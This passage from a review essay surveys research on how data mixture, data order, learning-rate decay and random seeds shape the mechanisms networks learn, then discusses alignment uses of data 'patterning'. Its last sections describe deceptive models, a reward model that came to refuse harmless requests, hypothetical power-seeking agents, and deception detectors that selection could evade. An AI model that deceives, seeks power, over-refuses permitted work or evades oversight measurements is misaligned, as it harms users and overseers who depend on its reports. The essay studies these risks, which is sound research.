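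The schedule sped up learning and improved final performance for a fixed amount of training, though an even distribution might catch up with much longer training. There is no sign that the schedule led to a different mechanism. In a related run, the model trained on eight groups of people one after another, and useful attention patterns appeared early. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of people in each group, which fits the idea that repetition makes the same circuit form sooner.

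The order of the data can also destroy stored facts while leaving the recall circuit largely intact. When a model was later trained only on new people, its recall of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, but its attention patterns hardly changed. A small network without attention forgot in a similar way, which suggests that the model mainly lost facts stored in its MLPs. A drop in recall alone therefore doesn't show that the recall circuit has disappeared.

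### Thresholds in the data mixture

A plateau may also last indefinitely if the facts make up too small a share of the data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with educational web text. They trained models with 70 million weights on 32 billion tokens, with three seeds for each mixture:

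| Biographies as a share of the data | Mean accuracy on the facts |
|---|---|
| 10%, 15% or 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Accuracy stayed near zero until the share reached about 25%, then climbed quickly. Model size had a similar threshold. With the same mixture, small models learned almost none of the facts, while models above a certain size learned most of them.

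More training didn't remove the threshold. At a share of 20%, the researchers trained the 70-million-weight model 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy was still near zero. In the experiment with 64,000 people and no web text, about 32 biographies per person were enough to get the model past the plateau.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by competition for limited capacity. Suppose that a model can store M bits of information, that a fraction r of the data consists of facts, and that each fact comes up with frequency p within that fraction. Storing one more bit about the facts lowers the total loss by rp. If F(M) is the lowest possible loss on web text for a model that uses all its capacity on it, spending the last bit on web text lowers the total loss by (1 − r) times the slope of F. Facts become worth storing when

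$$r\,p > (1-r)\,\lvert F'(M)\rvert$$

Because all the facts are equally common, they all become worth storing at about the same point, which makes the change abrupt. Web text offers diminishing returns, so the right-hand side falls as the model grows, and larger models start storing facts at a lower share. If the web-text loss follows a power law with exponent α, the frequency a fact needs overall is proportional to

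$$\frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

The researchers estimated α as 0.283 from the loss on web text, so a model with twice the capacity should learn facts 2.4 times as rare. When they measured the threshold directly, the exponent was 1.152 rather than the predicted 1.283. That gives a factor of about 2.2, which is reasonably close.

The theory also predicts that removing some facts can help, because each remaining fact appears more often if the facts' total share of the data stays the same. Gu and colleagues confirmed this in a model with 410 million weights and 1.28 million biographies. Accuracy was near zero when they kept all the biographies, 23.5% when they kept a quarter, and 39.8% when they kept 56.25%. It fell back to near zero when they kept 62.5%.

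The explanation assumes a learner that makes the best use of its capacity, so it doesn't describe how a circuit forms. A permanent limit is also hard to distinguish from a very long delay. The training needed grew exponentially or faster as the share of biographies fell, so a model just below the threshold might still learn the facts after an impractically long time.

Some of the experiments tested learning of a general procedure instead of separate facts. Gu and colleagues added worked examples of finding the slope between two points to mathematical text, then varied how much of this text they mixed with web text. Again there was a threshold in the share of mathematical text. With 40% mathematical text, a model solved 60% of random test problems, although it had seen fewer than 5% of all possible problems. It had probably learned a way to calculate slopes, so the mixture can influence whether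 a model learns such a procedure. But the researchers measured only the answers, not the computation behind them.

Thresholds cause problems for methods based on slight changes to the data, including patterning. Raising the share of biographies from 10% to 15% had no visible effect, while raising it from 30% to 35% added 20 percentage points. Someone measuring well below the threshold could wrongly conclude that adding more biographies would not help. Results from small models may be misleading in the same way. In the induction and reward-model experiments, weights or examples chosen with a small model also worked on larger ones, but such choices could fail to carry over when only the larger model is above the threshold.

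### Separating data order from the learning rate

In most pretraining, the learning rate changes over time as well. A step of SGD is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

where g is the gradient on the current batch and η is the learning rate. Halving the learning rate has the same effect on this step as halving the loss on every example in the batch. If the learning rate falls during training, changing the order of the data is therefore also a form of reweighting.

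Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* that many curricula have seemed to bring little benefit because they put the best text last, when the learning rate is lowest. In one of their standard settings, the learning rate follows a cosine curve from 0.003 down to 0.00001. Excluding the short warm-up, the first tenth of the data gets 19.8% of the sum of all learning rates and the last tenth gets 0.23%. With a constant rate, each would get 10%. These shares are only a rough guide to how much each part of the data influences the model, because later training can overwrite what the model learned earlier and the usual optimisers rescale the gradients.

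To test the explanation, Luo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens of web text. They compared text sorted by an automatic quality score, with the best last, to text in random order. With a constant learning rate, the sorted order gave a lower loss on held-out high-quality text. When the rate decayed in one of the usual ways, most of this advantage disappeared. The advantage also shrank as they made the decay longer or the final rate lower, so when sorting appears not to help, the learning-rate schedule may be the reason.

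The learning-rate schedule can change which order looks best. Some earlier researchers split the data into stages and sorted within each one, so that good text also appeared early. Luo and colleagues found that this beat simple sorting under cosine decay, though it was still worse than a random order. Under a constant learning rate, simple sorting was better.

Keeping the learning rate constant is only a partial solution, because lowering it near the end of training reduces the effect of gradient noise. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that a linear decay to zero beat other schedules for models trained on a compute-optimal amount of data. A sorted order at a constant rate could therefore beat a random order at the same rate but still lose to a random order with a good decay schedule.

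Luo and colleagues addressed this by lowering the learning rate only moderately, to about a third of its peak in their setting, and by averaging the weights of the last few checkpoints. Averaging reduces noise without shrinking the updates on the best text. With both changes, the sorted order raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over a random order with standard decay. This comparison matters most in practice, but it changes the data order, the decay and the averaging all at once. They report that averaging helped more with sorted data than with a random order, so the gain doesn't seem to come from averaging alone.

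The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller test of the same interaction. It compares a cosine schedule with one that stays constant until the last 10% of training and then decays, each with and without extra curated data in that last part. The run with late decay and extra curated data scored best, but the extra data slightly lowered the score with the cosine schedule. The report suggests that a model needs time to adjust to new data and that the cosine schedule leaves the learning rate too low for this. A single comparison of four runs can't establish the reason, but the result agrees with the larger study.

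The end of training may not be the best place for high-quality data. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested the same high-quality data in different tenths of training. The best position was the one whose training batches had the lowest loss under the final model. When the learning rate falls in steps, this position can come well before the end of training.

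These results also affect how to interpret the other experiments on order. Elgaar and Amiri used the same learning-rate settings for all their orders. If the rate changed during training, the model saw a different kind of text at the highest rate under each order. This could explain part of the difference between the original verb order and its reverse. Comparing the orders, each with its best learning-rate schedule, would show whether an order can improve the final model. Running every order at a constant rate would show the effect of order more directly.

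The data schedule that began with fewer people is less exposed to this problem. Zucchet and colleagues used a cosine learning-rate schedule, so most people first appeared after the rate had begun to fall, but the model still recalled more facts about the whole population. Their data schedule used the high early rate to form the recall circuit, whereas Luo and colleagues wanted to keep the rate high for the best text at the end.

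The learning-rate studies measure loss and benchmark scores, so they don't provide evidence about mechanisms. Question formation would be a suitable task for testing whether data order and learning rate affect mechanisms too. One could train on the same sentences with the centre-embedded ones first or last, using both constant and decaying learning rates. If the order changed the grammar rule the network learned only when the rate decayed, the cause would probably be the unequal weight that decay gives the two types of sentence. If the order also changed the rule at a constant rate, that would be better evidence that what a network learns first affects which mechanism it ends up with.

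## Repeated runs on the same data: do mechanisms converge?

If two networks trained on the same sentences in different orders learn different grammar rules, the order may be responsible, or the difference may be due to chance. In the parenthesis and question tasks, changing the seed was often enough to change the rule, so researchers have to judge any claim to control which rule a network learns against the variation between runs that differ only in seed.

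### How many runs a claim of control needs

Suppose that 30% of networks learn the nesting rule on the original data and 50% learn it on altered data. A researcher who trains one network on each data set has a 35% chance (0.5 × 0.7) of seeing nesting only on the altered data. If the alteration did nothing, that chance would still be 21% (0.3 × 0.7), so one pair of runs is weak evidence that the alteration had an effect. The researcher would need about 93 networks on each data set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

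Large effects can be detected with far fewer runs. If four networks trained on the original data all learn one mechanism and four trained on the altered data all learn another, the effect is probably real, since randomly assigning these eight results to the two groups would produce that split only 1 time in 70.

A few runs that agree can still miss a less common outcome. If a share q of all runs would learn some other mechanism, the probability of never seeing it in n runs is

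$$(1-q)^n$$

If 53% of all runs would turn out differently, there is still a 5% chance that none of four runs does, so four identical results don't rule out that half of all runs would. At the same 5% chance, the share is 26% for ten runs and 3% for 100 runs.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but the 100 parenthesis networks for each altered data set had only ten sets of starting weights. Networks with the same starting weights may resemble one another, so they can provide less information than 100 independent runs.

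### Agreement between language models

The best evidence that language models converge on the same algorithm comes from comparisons across checkpoints and model sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. In the task they examined most closely, the model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

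In the 160-million-weight model, this takes three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Other heads pass this on, which directs attention away from "John". Finally, name-mover heads copy "Mary" into the prediction, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

The heads that did these jobs changed during training. One head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, and others took over. To test whether the algorithm also changed, Tigges and colleagues disabled the heads responsible for each step and compared the damage with the damage from disabling every head that could have contributed to that step. The name-mover and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the effect, and the heads in the earlier steps generally accounted for more than half. These shares stayed fairly stable after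 the circuit formed and were also high in the larger models.

This is evidence of a stable algorithm carried out by changing components. But the researchers designed the measurements around the circuit they found at the end of training, so the measurements could detect that algorithm fading more easily than a second algorithm operating beside it. They also had only one run of each size, so the study doesn't show what another seed would have learned. They warn that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, might give different results.

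*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared seeds by adding nine runs to each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, bringing the total to 50. Each new seed changed both the starting weights and the order and grouping of the training documents. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was similar across seeds, except in two of the ten largest models, whose loss had spiked during training.

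Models with similar accuracy still gave different answers to some questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal vectors. The classifiers did about equally well across seeds. The researchers describe the representations as similar, but they measured only how much information each model contained and how its vectors changed between its own checkpoints, and did not directly compare the vectors of two seeds. A classifier may also find information that the model never uses. They also analyzed weight statistics,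 much as Elgaar and Amiri later did for curricula, and found the same sequence of phases in every run except the two outliers, but none of these measurements identifies a circuit.

The small language model from the induction experiment allows a comparison of components. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues list the heads involved in induction for four seeds. The heads in each layer have numbers from 0 to 7:

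| Seed | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Current-token head (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 3 |

A head's number within its layer doesn't matter, because swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. The number of induction heads is a real but small difference. Two of the runs had one and the other two had a pair.

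The susceptibility maps also had the same overall arrangement in all four runs, including the spacing fin. The fin developed differently, though. A group of spaces broke away from the main body of the map during training in seeds 1 and 2, but not in seeds 3 and 4. Wang and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye and examined the last three seeds less closely than the first, so the comparison is better evidence that the runs learned a similar organisation than that they learned an identical algorithm.

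### Runs that fall into separate groups

These results might suggest that seeds matter little outside artificial tasks. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found otherwise when they trained many more runs and looked at the whole distribution of scores. (An earlier version had the title *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities*.)

In one experiment, transformers were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the scores formed a high group, from networks that could handle the longer numbers, and a low group, from networks that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a single seed followed from size to size could show a sudden breakthrough because it happened to fall in the low group at one size and the high group at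 the next.

An average hides this pattern. Suppose that successful networks score 90% and the others 0%. If the share of successes rises from 45% to 55%, the average rises from 40.5% to 49.5%, although no network scores near either average. The average would rise by the same amount if every run improved by nine points. The most common score, however, changes from 0% to 90%. Someone who trained only three networks would find all of them in the same group about a quarter of the time and might conclude that seeds make no difference.

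The average score across runs can even fall while the successful networks improve. In a counting task, widening the network over some range lowered the average because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful ones kept getting better. Reports of an intervention should therefore give both the share of runs in each group and the average score within it.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of data on a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. They gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights, 80 times for each data mixture, and trained the whole model further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

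| MMLU questions as a share of the data | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | near 0% in most runs |
| 10% | one group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | around 25% or more in every run |

Guessing among the options gives 25%, so a score near zero means the model failed to answer in the right format. The data mixture changed how likely a run was to learn the format, which is the kind of control that comparing many runs can detect. But the 80 runs shared most of their starting weights, so they don't show how much complete pretraining runs would differ.

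The two groups also appeared in the loss on the questions, so they were not just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong. The losses on the training mixture, however, had a single smooth peak. This helps reconcile the findings with those of van der Wal and colleagues, since runs can agree closely on overall loss and broad averages but divide sharply on one ability.

In the question task, Zhao and colleagues used 80 seeds for each mixture of copied statements. Even when all the statements were centre-embedded, some networks still learned the linear rule. Qin and colleagues, a group that included several of the same researchers, had reported that such data reliably produced the hierarchical rule. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their own sentences may not have been varied enough. The discrepancy is a reason to doubt that a given percentage of centre-embedded sentences will always produce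 the same rule.

Changing the data may also fail because the network is too small. In the addition task, no networks succeeded until they had at least three layers, or at least two heads per layer when the researchers varied the width. Successful runs appeared abruptly at those sizes, well before they became the majority. If a mechanism forms in 5% of runs, the architecture can support it, so it makes sense to look for data that make it form more often. If it never forms in hundreds of runs, the architecture may be preventing it.

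Zhao and colleagues compared scores, not internal computations, so two groups of scores don't necessarily correspond to exactly two mechanisms.

### Clock, pizza and the level of description

Whether two runs have learned the same mechanism can also depend on how detailed the description is. Researchers have disagreed about this in modular addition, where numbers wrap around to zero after reaching a limit. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1.

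Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two algorithms for this task. Both place each number t on a circle of radius 1, which for a 12-hour clock means at an angle of 30t degrees. The clock algorithm adds the angles. For 10 + 3 it gets 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The network can do this with formulas such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

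which require multiplying the two inputs.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points. The point for 10 is (0.5, −0.87) and the point for 3 is (0, 1), so the average is about (0.25, 0.07). This lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°, and doubling the angle gives 30° again. The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, but not always on the same side of it:

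| Sum | Angles added | Direction of the average | Direction doubled | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 390° = 30° | 15° | 30° | 0.26 |
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 390° = 30° | 195° | 390° = 30° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 420° = 60° | none | none | 0 |

So each possible answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of pizza. In the last row, the two numbers are directly opposite each other, so their average is the centre. The centre isn't in any slice, so the algorithm can't find the answer.

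The two algorithms also give different scores to a candidate answer c. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers, the scores are

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{pizza: } \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance from the centre. A pizza network should therefore be more confident about 6 + 7 than about 10 + 3, while a clock network should be equally confident about both.

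Zhong and colleagues used this difference to identify the algorithms in transformers trained to add modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention behaved as if it used the clock algorithm, and one with fixed, uniform attention behaved as if it used the pizza algorithm. This makes sense because the clock algorithm multiplies inputs, which ordinary attention can do, whereas the pizza algorithm needs only averages and absolute values.

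Real networks use several circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers, so two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% when the researchers kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three. The clock network scored 100% with three. Other networks used more complicated methods, or several imperfect pizzas at once. All of these networks trained on the same task, so a fixed set of examples did not determine a single algorithm. The clearest reported cause of the difference was the architecture, not the seed.

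In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that clock and pizza are both versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number by combining its remainders. For example, 10 + 3 = 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by either 3 or 4. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, only 1, 4, 7 and 10 leave that remainder when divided by 3, and only 1, 5 and 9 do when divided by 4. Only 1 is in both sets, so 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12.

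A prime limit such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate sets, in which the numbers lie close together on a circle but don't have exactly the same remainder. Each neuron responds to one such set. Neurons that use different circles favour different sets containing the answer, so adding up their outputs gives the answer a higher total than the other numbers.

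Their theory also predicts how many circles a network needs. With n possible answers and m randomly chosen circles, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm with a probability of at least ρ if

$$m > \frac{2\log n - 2\log(2-2\rho)}{\log(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, five circles are enough for n = 59 and seven for n = 590. The researchers found that the number of circles in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of n, both in clock and pizza networks and in those without attention.

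This is good evidence that the networks share a general strategy, although the theory assumes that each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency, which the researchers checked by experiment. The evidence doesn't refute the distinction Zhong and colleagues made, because the abstract algorithm doesn't specify whether the network multiplies or averages its inputs, and this choice affects its confidence on particular sums. The pizza description is also incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by running every possible input through the MLP, which doesn't explain how the MLP does the doubling.

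For someone trying to control which mechanism a network learns, it is useful to distinguish two mechanisms only when they behave differently on inputs that matter. Clock and pizza may count as the same outcome if the network only has to add correctly, but they count as different outcomes if it also has to be equally confident about every pair of numbers. Researchers should choose the level of description before they train the networks, because if they choose it afterwards, they could count the same runs as either agreeing or disagreeing.

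### Path dependence

Separate runs can reach the same mechanism by different routes, as happened with the spacing fin. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), an essay by Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger, examines whether the route affects the result. They define path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training process.

If path dependence is high, circuits that form early persist and determine what the network learns later. Choosing the order of the data should then be a powerful form of control, and a test halfway through training should be a good guide to the finished model. If path dependence is low, later training replaces early circuits, and runs that develop differently end up with the same mechanisms. Changing the order would then achieve little, and getting a different mechanism would require changing the data mixture used through the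 end of training, the architecture, or the training objective. Tests halfway through training would also be a less reliable guide to the finished model.

The patterning equation fits the second case better because it comes from a posterior that depends on which examples are in the data but not on their order. Hebbar and Hubinger argue that if path dependence is high enough, no such formula can predict the outcome, because some solutions are much easier for training to reach than others. Researchers would then have to work out what the network learns at each stage.

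The essay takes no position on which case is more common. It lists several properties that might go together, including variation between seeds, sensitivity to early interventions and the survival of early circuits, but describes the connection between them as an unproven hypothesis. This caution is justified, because an early intervention could change the result of training even if almost every ordinary run reached the same one. A commenter on the essay described a small network trained with a penalty on large weights for about 100 steps and then without it. For at least 5,000 more steps, its decision boundary remained different from that of a network trained without the penalty from the start.

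Other commenters argued that path dependence probably varies between training processes and shouldn't be treated as a single fact about machine learning, and Hubinger agreed. The earlier cases support this view. Induction heads caught up after researchers temporarily withheld the most helpful samples, but in the image-label task, in-context learning never appeared if the competing strategy had fully formed first.

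A direct test would be to train one group of networks on data A and then B, and another on B and then A, with many seeds in each group. Both groups would then train for a long time on the same mixture of A and B. If the share of each mechanism became the same in both groups, the final mixture would have decided the outcome. If the shares still differed between groups by more than the variation between seeds could explain, the order would have had a lasting effect.

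Hebbar and Hubinger also describe how averages across networks could mislead. If each mechanism is stable, an early intervention may either fade almost completely or push the network permanently to the other mechanism. An average effect half the expected size could then mean that half the networks switched completely and the rest did not change.

### Agreement on one data set and the effect of another

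Agreement between seeds shows that the starting weights and the shuffling of the data make little difference, but the choice of data may still matter. Every run on one data set might learn mechanism A because that data set strongly favours it, while every run on another data set might learn B. All 100 parenthesis networks trained with extra almost-nested strings followed the counting rule, but many networks trained on other data did not.

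The same limit applies to the studies of language models. Tigges and colleagues compared models all trained on the Pile, and van der Wal and colleagues reshuffled that dataset for each seed. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the shared data may explain why models of different sizes learn tasks at similar times, since all the models encounter a given skill equally often. If so, a different mixture of data could change what the models converge on.

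GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for the task with John and Mary. In the original study of GPT-2, copy-suppression heads hurt performance by lowering the probability of the correct name, while in Pythia they help by lowering the probability of the wrong name. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compared the two families with a test that doesn't require describing the algorithm. They made variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then measured how easily a linear transformation could turn one model's internal activity into another's. If the variants of one model are no more similar to each other than to the second model, they treat the two models as using the same algorithm.

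The resulting score runs from 0 to 1. On 600 small networks with known algorithms, the test distinguished six hand-written ways of checking whether a list contains each number exactly once. On the task with the two names, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two language-model families, but 0.13 between them.

GPT-2 and Pythia differ in architecture and training procedure as well as in data, so this comparison can't show which of these caused the difference. Training several seeds of one architecture on each of two data mixtures would isolate the effect of the data. If the scores were high within each mixture and low between them, the networks trained on each mixture would have converged on a mechanism determined by the data.

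## Proposed uses for AI alignment and the objections to them

Two networks that get similar scores in tests may still behave differently in new situations. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) bases an argument about AI alignment on this possibility. The paper defines alignment as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a person wants.

Developers mostly align a model by changing what it trains on. They fine-tune it on examples of good behaviour, or use human preferences to decide which responses to reinforce. These methods affect the internal mechanism only indirectly, and tests of the finished model cover only the inputs someone thought to try. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that alignment requires understanding how data shape internal structure and how that structure determines generalisation. They also cite research in which further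 training easily undid safety fine-tuning, which suggests the fine-tuning made only shallow changes. They named the practical half of their programme "patterning" about a year before the first experiments.

The parenthesis networks support the claim that tests are not enough, since all of them did almost perfectly on familiar strings but disagreed on unfamiliar ones. It is less clear that alignment *requires* a theory of internal structure, because Qin and colleagues reasoned about sentences to control which grammar rule a network learned, and Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying with a simple rule about repeated pairs.

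Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues doubt that trial and error will continue to suffice. They argue that engineers first built steam engines this way but needed thermodynamics to keep them safe as pressures and temperatures rose. The comparison supports developing some theory of training, but not singular learning theory in particular. They also concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

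### Simple policies that miss the goal

A network may not learn the wanted behaviour even from data that specify it perfectly. According to the free-energy formula, a simple solution with a slightly higher loss can hold more of the posterior than an accurate but complex one when the number of examples is limited. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think this could matter for human values, which involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. A shortcut that complies with those values on most training inputs may be much simpler than the values themselves.

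Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the formula to reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and receives rewards. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the regret G is the difference between the highest average reward possible and the average reward the policy earns. Regret takes the place of loss:

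$$F \approx n\,G(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

Here n is the number of episodes, or attempts at the task. Suppose that a simple policy has a regret higher by δG and an LLC lower by δλ than the best policy. The posterior favours the simple policy as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

They tested the idea with a simulated mouse on an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the reward is worth more the sooner it arrives. In the main setting, 40% of episodes always put the cheese in the top-left corner, and the rest put it in a random square. The best policy is to go straight to the cheese, but going to the corner often works too. The networks learned in stages:

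| What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate (25 networks) |
|---|---|
| moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The regret dropped and the LLC estimate rose at each change of policy, as the theory predicts. If training had stopped at the second stage, the mouse would have gone to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Someone who tested it only with the cheese in the corner would not have noticed this.

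The LLC estimates for the last two policies differ by about 203. Taken at face value, they imply that the posterior favours the corner policy until about 250,000 episodes if its regret is 0.01 higher than the other policy's, or until about 3 million if its regret is only 0.001 higher. A policy that fails badly but rarely can have a very small average regret, so this kind of failure could last a long time.

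The experiment showed that networks in one small environment learned simpler policies first, and that the LLC estimate tracked the changes. It did not test whether the formula predicts when a network will switch policies. Many other explanations of training would also predict simple behaviour before complex behaviour, and Elliott and colleagues say the exact relation between their posterior and gradient descent is still unknown. Their theorem covers policies that are not the best overall only under an extra condition, which has to be verified in each case.

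When later rewards kept more of their value, speed mattered less, and some groups of networks skipped the corner stage and went directly from the first policy to the last. The networks in the table all eventually learned the right policy, so their misalignment was temporary. It would have been permanent if the cheese had always been in the corner during training, because going to the corner would then have earned the full reward.

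Elliott and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the same reasoning may apply to power-seeking. An agent trained in many environments may benefit from acquiring resources in most of them. A general habit of acquiring resources could be simpler than a separate policy for each environment, and the posterior might favour it even if it earned slightly less reward.

### What Wang and Murfet propose

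In an appendix to *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet describe several uses for alignment that they call "prospective". The most direct is to make an unwanted solution more complex. Researchers would measure the susceptibilities of two competing policies, find the training examples that raise the unwanted policy's LLC more than the other's, and give those examples extra weight. For the mouse, this would mean looking for arrangements of mouse and cheese that make the corner policy more complex without doing the same to the cheese policy.

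The parenthesis experiment is a small version of this proposal, and it worked much better in one direction than in the other. For the mouse, moving the cheese more often is a simpler remedy, since the networks did not learn the policies that favour the corner when the cheese was equally likely to be in any square. But that remedy requires knowing that the corner is the problem, so susceptibilities would be most useful where nobody has identified the shortcut.

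Wang and Murfet also propose constraints on internal structure. An honesty constraint would require that no component respond to patterns of deception in the data. A robustness constraint would require that a network's computations not differ much between two chosen kinds of input. If power-seeking corresponds to an identifiable structure, researchers could choose data that keep that structure from forming.

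The honesty constraint requires a step that the experiments have not tried. A component's response to a pattern is its average susceptibility to the tokens in that pattern. The patterning equation is used to change posterior averages, but a susceptibility is a covariance. To push it to zero, researchers would have to measure how each training example changes the covariance. This means estimating how three quantities vary together instead of two, which is usually noisier. An average of zero might also result from strong positive responses to some deceptive texts cancelling strong negative responses to others.

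The closest existing result comes from the induction experiment, in which Wang and Murfet removed the training signal for repeated pairs. The heads' average susceptibility to those pairs became about ten times smaller, which shows that intervening on the data can greatly weaken a network's response to a pattern. In this case, however, the network also lost much of its ability to copy.

### Specifying the wanted structure

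Patterning can calculate a data change only after someone has chosen a target. Nobody knows how to express honesty as a set of posterior averages, so the method may just replace the problem of describing good behaviour with the harder problem of describing good internal structure.

Wang and Murfet accept that specification is difficult, but think it may be easier than specifying good behaviour through training data alone. They suggest studying known misaligned models, recording how their components respond to data, and turning the common features into constraints. Researchers could then work from examples without defining misalignment in advance. But this approach needs misaligned models to study, and models deliberately trained to deceive may differ internally from models that learn to deceive by accident.

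The reward-model experiment offers a more practical answer because its target was a set of benchmark losses, so nobody had to describe a mechanism. Wang and colleagues write that the same method applies to any bias a benchmark can measure. They suggest it could in principle extend to harder-to-define biases such as sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user), for instance by contrasting more and less sycophantic data.

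This makes specification easier but gives up part of the original aim, which was to shape internal structure because tests of behaviour on chosen inputs are inadequate. A benchmark loss is itself such a test. When the target contained only three losses, the reward model came to favour refusals of some harmless requests. A target with separate losses for those requests largely prevented this. The researchers could refine the target because the benchmark already covered such requests. A benchmark can also omit something important, and it would not reveal a failure on inputs it does not cover.

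### Using one measurement as both target and check

A measurement that detects deception in ordinary networks may become less reliable once developers choose training data to improve its score. The new data might remove the deception, or it might produce a kind of deception that the measurement misses.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 networks are deceptive, and an internal measurement flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. If developers keep only the unflagged networks, they keep 760 honest networks and 20 deceptive ones, which reduces the deceptive share from 20% to 2.6%. Repeating the measurement on these networks would reveal nothing, because they have all already passed it. A second measurement that also catches 90% of deceptive networks, and whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, would find 18 of the remaining 20.

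Choosing data could be worse than this kind of filtering, because the new data might make the undetected type of deception more common. Şahin and colleagues saw something similar when they penalised the attention pattern of induction heads and the model learned another way to copy.

Wang and Murfet do not address this problem in their discussion of alignment, but their method suggests a partial reply. Şahin and colleagues put the attention pattern into the loss, so every training step rewarded the model for avoiding it. Patterning uses the measurement only to set the data weights, so the network never receives a training signal for changing the measurement and is under less direct pressure to evade it.

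This protection weakens if researchers try many interventions and keep the one with the best measurement. Wang and colleagues chose the target and strength for their reward model after comparing several options on two benchmarks. Online patterning, which repeatedly measures the model and adjusts its training, would give the measurement even more influence over the result.

The best safeguard is to check the result with a measurement that was not used to choose the data. In the induction experiment, researchers set the token weights using susceptibilities and confirmed the effect using attention scores. The reward-model experiment had a weaker safeguard because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test. For deception, researchers would need at least two ways of detecting it that do not fail on the same models, and would have to keep one of them out of data selection entirely.

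### Data that support both wanted and unwanted mechanisms

The same text can help a model learn both to deceive and to recognise deception. Court records of fraud, for example, explain how a swindle works, and a model needs this knowledge to warn someone who is about to fall for one. A model with no component that responds to patterns of deception might not deceive anyone, but it might also fail to give such warnings. Power-seeking raises the same difficulty. If many successful policies involve acquiring resources, the episodes that teach an agent to acquire them also teach it to do its work.

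Wang and Murfet reply that simply filtering the data is too crude, because one pattern can appear across many examples. They hope to use susceptibilities to find changes to the data that affect an unwanted pattern without affecting others. The patterning equation allows for this, because a researcher can include an observable for the mechanism they want to keep and set its target change to zero.

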